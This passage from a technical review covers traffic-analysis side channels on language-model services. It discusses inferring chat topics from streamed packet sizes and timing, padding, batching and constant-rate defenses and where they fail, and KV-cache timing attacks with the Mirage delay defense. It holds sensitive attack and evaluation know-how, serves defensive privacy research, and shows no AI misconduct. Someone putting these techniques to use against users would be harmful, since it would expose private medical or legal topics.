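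That is encouraging for the defenses, but it isn't proof, because McDonald and Bar Or did not publish the same projection for defended traffic, and AUPRC is an unreliable guide to precision when targets are this rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUPRC of only 84.0% but a projected precision of 100% at 5% recall, while GPT-4.1-mini on Azure had an AUPRC of 89.7% but a projected precision of 2.3% at the same recall.

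The projections of 100% precision are shaky because a test with a few thousand unrelated questions can't show how a classifier would behave on millions. The test produced no false alarms among 2,343 questions, but by the usual 95% standard, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 780. At that rate, the observer in the example would get around 1,280 false alarms along with the five real cases, and precision would be 0.4%. McDonald and Bar Or warn that their projections are extrapolations and recommend reading them conservatively.

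### Whether padding removes the practical risk

Microsoft wrote that Azure's padding reduced the attack to a level the company no longer considered a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or are more cautious in the paper, writing that padding likely removes the practical risk under current techniques but that better attacks could change that. This judgment seems reasonable when an observer screens millions of people using one conversation each, but some of their other findings make it harder to accept more generally.

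The first is that all three types of classifier improved as they trained on more of the 121,111 recordings of GPT-4o on Azure, BERT most of all. Microsoft didn't repeat this experiment with padded traffic, but since padding adds noise, extra examples might help an attacker there as well. An observer can also record encrypted traffic now and analyze it years later with a better classifier, as Bar Or pointed out on the podcast.

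Repeated conversations would also help the observer. At 10% recall, the classifier's false alarm rate is one in 2,343. If the observer flags only people who set off the classifier in both of two conversations, and the errors are independent, the chance of two false alarms is about one in 5.5 million. With 10,000 people asking unrelated questions for each person who asks about money laundering both times, precision rises from 2.3% to about 85%, but recall falls to 1%. The real improvement would be smaller, because people tend to ask similar things again and the errors would not be fully independent. McDonald and Bar Or mention the risk from repeated conversations but did not test it, nor did they test longer conversations.

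Then there are the services that already sent tokens in groups. Judging by the simulation, batches of about five should have made most of them fairly safe. The actual recordings were less reassuring:

| Model | Estimated tokens per message | Best AUPRC | Projected precision at 5% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 100% |
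| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% |

Alibaba's result surprised McDonald, who had doubted the attack would work on messages of that size. One possible explanation is that the simulation always merged the same number of messages, while a real server may send whatever is ready, so the size of each group reveals how quickly the model was working. McDonald and Bar Or don't settle the question, but they recommend testing each service separately. This is sensible because GPT-4o-mini responded differently from the other models to the same simulated defense.

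Making a model's answers more random doesn't seem to be a substitute for padding or batching. McDonald and Bar Or varied GPT-4o's temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 on Azure and found no statistically significant effect on the attack. Pouryousef and colleagues had more success with a related problem, preventing an observer from identifying which model a service was using. Rewording the prompts cut the observer's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature also helped, though unevenly.

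Microsoft advises users to choose a provider that has added protection, avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, turn off streaming or use a VPN. A VPN hides which service someone is contacting and may mix the chatbot's traffic with other traffic. But an ordinary VPN wraps each packet without making packet sizes uniform or adding delays, and much of the pattern of sizes and timing can remain.

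McDonald and Bar Or recommend that providers combine random padding with batches of about ten tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the first token in each batch would wait 180 ms, which most people would barely notice. They tested the two defenses only separately, so it is unclear how much the combination would help with a model like GPT-4o-mini. Bar Or prefers not to stream at all when nobody is waiting to read the answer, for example when a program is labeling a folder of photos.

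## Tests in real applications, and delays that hide cache hits (late 2025 to 2026)

A provider that pads its API responses protects the connection between its servers and the caller. The caller is often another company's server, which runs a legal or medical assistant and passes the model's answer to the user over a second connection.

### Applications that discard the padding

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed seven common ways to deploy a language model and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run on their own websites. These chatbots grouped tokens and sent them in padded packets of several thousand bytes. The researchers judged them protected from how their traffic looked, without running the attack on them. DeepSeek's own chatbot, however, had no defense.

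Chatbots built on someone else's API were exposed even when the API had a defense. The answer reaches the user in three steps:

1. The provider sends the application's server a packet holding, say, two tokens and some filler.
2. The server decrypts the packet, extracts the text and throws the filler away.
3. The server sends the text to the user's browser over its own encrypted connection, usually one token per message and without padding.

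Someone listening on the user's Wi-Fi sees only the last step. Cloudflare's padding has the same limit when the client is another company's server.

Zhang and colleagues compared the GPT-4o API with a chatbot built on GPT with the web framework Next.js, using ten medical topics and ten legal ones. For the medical questions, the model had to pick an invented patient's diagnosis from a list. The legal questions were about contract clauses. For the API, which put two tokens in 98% of its packets, a classifier chose the right topic 73% of the time on medical data and 81% on legal data. For the chatbot, the figures were 92% and 89%. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

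The gap between the API and the chatbot was wider when the group tried to reconstruct the text. On a character-level scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the real medical answer was 0.47 for the API and 0.85 for the chatbot, and for legal answers it was 0.49 and 0.86. The API's batching therefore gave some protection, which the application removed.

The headline claim, that the attack succeeded on 95% of conversations, is less informative than the topic results. Success meant an average similarity of at least 50%, and the medical questions were so alike that prompts merely retrieved from the attacker's own collection scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning. With 100 legal topics, accuracy in identifying the topic was still 80% for the API and 92% for the chatbot, although the attacker needed 80,000 sample conversations, which cost $1,000.

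OpenAI added its obfuscation field in August 2025, two months before Zhang and colleagues' paper appeared, but they wrote that, to their knowledge, only Cloudflare explicitly claimed to pad an API. They give no dates for their recordings, so they may have collected the data before the change. They may also not have known about it, since McDonald and Bar Or didn't publish until November. And they reconstructed at least some of their packet data from the API's text output, which would leave out the filler even if OpenAI was already sending it. The 73% and 81% are best read as results for an API with batching but no padding. The chatbot figures don't depend on when the data was recorded, because the application's server would have discarded the filler anyway.

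The group attributes the lack of padding in applications to the work of changing the streaming format and the risk of breaking programs that read it. That risk applies mainly to public APIs, where outside developers write those programs. A company that runs a chatbot controls both the server and the web page, so it could add a padding field much as Cloudflare did. Next.js didn't offer this, so developers had to build it themselves.

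### When padding works

Zhang and colleagues estimated what padding would achieve by training a classifier on only the number of tokens in each group. In one example from DeepSeek's API, a packet was 804 bytes long, and each token came in a wrapper of about 264 bytes. Three wrappers take up 792 bytes, so an observer can infer that the packet carried three tokens with 12 characters in total. Padding each token to a common length hides the number of characters but not the number of tokens.

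The table shows how often the classifier chose the right topic from ten options. The vLLM services ran on the researchers' own machines, with speculative decoding set to six or three tokens.

| Service | Counts only, medical | Counts only, legal | Counts and lengths, medical | Counts and lengths, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 10.1% | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on GPT | 11.2% | 10.5% | 92.0% | 89.2% |
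| DeepSeek API | 72.6% | 53.8% | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek website | 73.3% | 54.5% | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| vLLM API, three tokens | 76.5% | 60.9% | 87.4% | 85.6% |
| vLLM chatbot, six tokens | 77.7% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 89.6% |

On GPT-4o, hiding the token lengths reduced the classifier to guessing, because nearly every group held two tokens and the counts carried no useful information. DeepSeek's model can predict several tokens at once, and the number varies with the text. Groups of three often marked a new line or list item, so the counts revealed the answer's structure. As with speculative decoding, padding has to cover the whole group, and the server can't send the tokens in a visible burst.

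The 11% figure is also a best case for padding, because it assumes that padding removes all information about length, which random filler doesn't do, and because the classifier didn't use the exact gaps between packets. Microsoft's classifier did use those gaps and still worked well against real random padding on GPT-4o-mini, though it had the easier task of spotting one topic.

### Dummy packets in simulation

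Zhang and colleagues also simulated dummy packets by copying existing packets into random positions. The columns show the ratio of dummy to real packets.

| Traffic | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, medical | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 22.5% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek, legal | 94.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 23.7% | 12.2% |
| GPT chatbot, medical | 90.5% | 94.0% | 95.8% | 82.5% | 32.5% |
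| GPT chatbot, legal | 90.6% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 38.6% |
| vLLM chatbot, medical | 68.8% | 94.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 31.9% |
| vLLM chatbot, legal | 87.0% | 90.9% | 77.1% | 17.2% | 13.0% |

They report an average accuracy loss of only 2% with up to 20% dummies, but this seems to be the average over every rate they tried from 1% to 20%. At 20%, accuracy was about ten points lower than without dummies, mostly because of the vLLM medical data. At higher rates accuracy usually collapsed, but the GPT chatbot kept most of its accuracy at 50% and lost none on legal data.

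The group doesn't say whether it retrained the classifier on traffic containing dummies, so it is hard to know how much protection the collapse represents. If it didn't, an attacker who did would do better than the table suggests. One hint that it did retrain is that accuracy in the vLLM medical row rose from 69% to 94% as the dummies increased from 1% to 5%, which would be strange for a single fixed classifier. Separate training runs, some of which went badly, would explain the rise, but then some of the low figures at 50% and 100% could also come from bad runs. Microsoft's simulation added dummies at a higher rate than any of these, and the attack on GPT-4o-mini still largely worked.

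### Two studies from 2026

In September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues reported how well different features of unpadded chat traffic identified the model that produced it. With all 168 features, their classifier chose correctly among ten models 95.7% of the time. It was right 94.2% of the time using only features of bursts (unbroken runs of packets in one direction), such as a burst's size, its duration and the gap before the next one. Its accuracy was 87.8% with packet sizes alone and 66.5% with timing alone.

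Pouryousef and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that a defense hiding only packet size or only timing would leave the main leak open. Removing a feature from a classifier leaves the traffic unchanged, while a defense changes the packets from which every feature is calculated. Padding all packets to one size, for example, would also change the number of bytes in every burst. It might remove one of the best clues, the size of the smallest burst in a response, which barely varied for any one model but took eight different values across the ten models. They suggest that fixed metadata may partly explain this pattern, and padding can easily hide that.

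The recordings are of chat streams, so they are directly relevant here, but most users would worry more about an observer learning the topic than learning which model they use. The signal for the request's category was spread more evenly between timing and packet sizes, with 55.4% accuracy from timing alone and 49.1% from packet sizes alone.

Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, tested defenses on traffic between AI agents that pass tasks to one another. The attacker tried to tell which of six kinds of task the agents were doing. This attacker was defense-aware, meaning that it trained its classifier on traffic the defense had already altered. It also searched for the best type of classifier and used features that padding can't erase, such as the number of messages.

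| Defense | Attacker's accuracy | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1× |
| Padding to a few standard sizes | 99% | 1.5× |
| Random dummy messages | 98% | 1.2× |
| Equal sizes, regular timing and fresh identifiers | 37% | 4.9× |
| Constant-rate cover | 23% | 16.2× |
| Constant-rate cover and fresh identifiers | 17% (guessing) | 16.2× |

Constant-rate cover fills gaps with dummy messages so that every task produces the same stream. Fresh identifiers give the agents new network identities each time, so an observer can't recognize them by address.

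We can't infer much about chatbots from the 99% result for padding. The agents' addresses alone identified the task every time, so no amount of padding could have helped while they stayed visible. Someone chatting with a model contacts the same service whatever the topic. The results for attackers who used one kind of information at a time are more relevant: timing alone gave 84%, message volume 68%, and the order and number of messages 45%. Padding does not reduce the 84% from timing. The timing leak in a chat stream could be a different size, since agents call different tools that take very different times to respond.

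The success of constant-rate cover applies better to chatbots, because a stream that never varies can't reveal the topic of a chat either. A chatbot would have to send output at a fixed rate and for the same length of time for every answer. The overhead would differ, since the factor of 16 reflects the spread of message sizes and task lengths in this particular traffic.

Dangol obtained the 17% by altering recordings. When the full defense ran live, the attacker still reached 30% accuracy, and the defense sent 13 times as much data and took 11 times as long. Dangol attributes the remaining leak to sub-millisecond timing differences on the single machine that ran the whole test, and expects ordinary network delays to mask them. The evidence is that accuracy fell to 17% when the timing features were removed, which does not test the defense on a real network.

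### Another customer on the same server

A different kind of observer can exploit cache timing without seeing anyone else's traffic. A model must process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. To save work, servers store the intermediate results in a KV cache and reuse them when another prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. The first token of the response to that second prompt then arrives sooner, even if the prompt comes from a different customer.

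An attacker can use cache hits to test guesses. Suppose a clinic's assistant puts the same instructions before every patient's name. The attacker sends those instructions followed by a guessed name and measures the time to first token. A quick reply suggests that someone has recently sent a prompt with that name. Padding does not help, because the attacker is timing replies to their own requests.

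The simplest remedy is to give each customer a separate cache, but the server must then process shared instructions again for each one. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that this made the median time to first token about 45% longer for a 14-billion-parameter model. Mirage keeps the shared cache but delays replies whose speed would reveal a cache hit.

Mirage first counts how many different continuations each account tries after a sensitive opening. The first goes through at full speed. If a second follows soon afterward, Mirage delays replies to that account for that opening until the count has decayed, which takes a little over two minutes after two quick guesses. Anonymous users share one count, so opening more connections doesn't give them more guesses.

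Delaying only the first token would not be enough. The model keeps working during the delay, so the next tokens pile up and then arrive all at once. Suppose a cached prompt produces its first token at 150 ms and another every 20 ms, while an uncached one would take 418 ms to start:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached, no defense | 150 ms | 170 ms | 190 ms |
| Cached, first token delayed | 418 ms | 418 ms | 418 ms |
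| Cached, whole stream shifted | 418 ms | 438 ms | 458 ms |
| Not cached | 418 ms | 438 ms | 458 ms |

With only the first token delayed, 13 more would be waiting behind it at 418 ms, and the burst would reveal the cache hit. Mirage instead calculates one delay,

delay = max(0, target − actual time to first token)

and adds it to every chunk. The gaps between chunks stay as they were. The delay happens at the gateway, after the model has produced the text, so the processor is free to serve other requests.

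Mirage uses a deliberately slow target. It estimates the 97th percentile of the time an uncached prompt of the same length would take under the current load, then adds a 20% margin and up to 10 ms of random variation. During lockdown, cache misses wait for the target too. Yan and Zhang also tried imitating the ordinary spread of uncached times, which cut the average delay from 35 ms to 10 ms. But a classifier could then tell hits from misses with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.53 for the slow target, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

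Some servers handle cached prompts first, so an attacker can also send many guesses together and see which reply comes back first. During lockdown, Mirage holds these replies until the group is complete, then releases them in random order.

In tests on three models, these measures cut the success rates of three published attacks to 0.4% or less on every model. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of an attack that recovers the first token of a private name or condition fell from 92.4% to 0.2%. Most of the tests ran one request at a time, which favored the attacker by making timing differences easier to see.

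### What the proof assumes

Yan and Zhang call the defense provable, but the proof depends on three assumptions:

- Mirage has recognized the opening as sensitive, counts all the guesses under that same opening, and has put it into lockdown.
- Once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more about the cache.
- The distributions of first-token times for hits and misses differ by at most δ, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

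If all three hold, no test on the complete stream can flag hits more than δ more often than it flags misses. The attacker also learns at most δ bits from each guess. After R independent repeats of one guess, the advantage is at most

1 − (1 − δ)^R

The proof's weak point is the size of δ. Yan and Zhang estimate it at about 0.06, based on the classifier that scored 0.53. As they acknowledge, this is only a lower bound, since a better classifier might give a higher value. Other classifiers in the same paper scored up to 0.63, which would give 0.26 by the same conversion. Even with δ at 0.06, the formula allows an advantage of 71% after 20 repeats. The measurements are more reassuring than the proof, since no classifier came close to that advantage.

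The test of the second assumption also gave an odd result. The gaps after the first token distinguished hits from misses on Llama 3 8B with a score of 0.90 without Mirage, but only 0.53 with it. Yet Mirage adds the same delay to every chunk, which leaves those gaps unchanged and so can't remove information from them. Yan and Zhang explain that the target follows the current load on the server, but the target only affects when the stream starts. Something else must have differed between the two tests, and until someone identifies it, the second assumption looks less secure than the score of 0.53 suggests.

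### What Mirage costs

Mirage adds almost no delay for ordinary users as long as they stay out of lockdown. Median time to first token on public prompts was 55.2 ms with Mirage and 54.4 ms without. For a sensitive prompt on Llama 3 8B, it was 150 ms on a first visit and 418 ms during an attack.

Mirage saves the most time over separate caches when the server is busy. With 64 customers sharing one sensitive opening at 16 requests a second, the first token took 611 ms with Mirage, 542 ms with no defense and 1,858 ms with separate caches. That test used a single count for all customers, so Mirage was delaying many requests that weren't attacks.

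In another test, Mirage's single count delayed 93% of legitimate requests, from 25 ms to 87 ms, because many users asking different questions looked like one attacker guessing. Counting each account separately brought this down to zero, but only in a simulation. Separate counts also wouldn't help someone who asks two different questions about the same sensitive document in quick succession. As Yan and Zhang describe the rule, even a follow-up message in a conversation would count as a new continuation. The extra quarter of a second is a short delay, but it would affect many people besides attackers.

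A patient attacker could wait for the count to decay between guesses. In a test set up to favor this attacker, where the count returned to zero each time and the victim's prompt never left the cache, the attack found the secret 76.5% of the time. Yan and Zhang argue that on a real server, other traffic would push the victim's prompt out of the cache during those waits. That depends on how long the provider keeps cached prompts, and a service that kept them for hours would need a slower decay. Providers can also delay the first request too, which closes the gap completely but raised the time for a legitimate cache hit from 44 ms to 476 ms on the smallest model.
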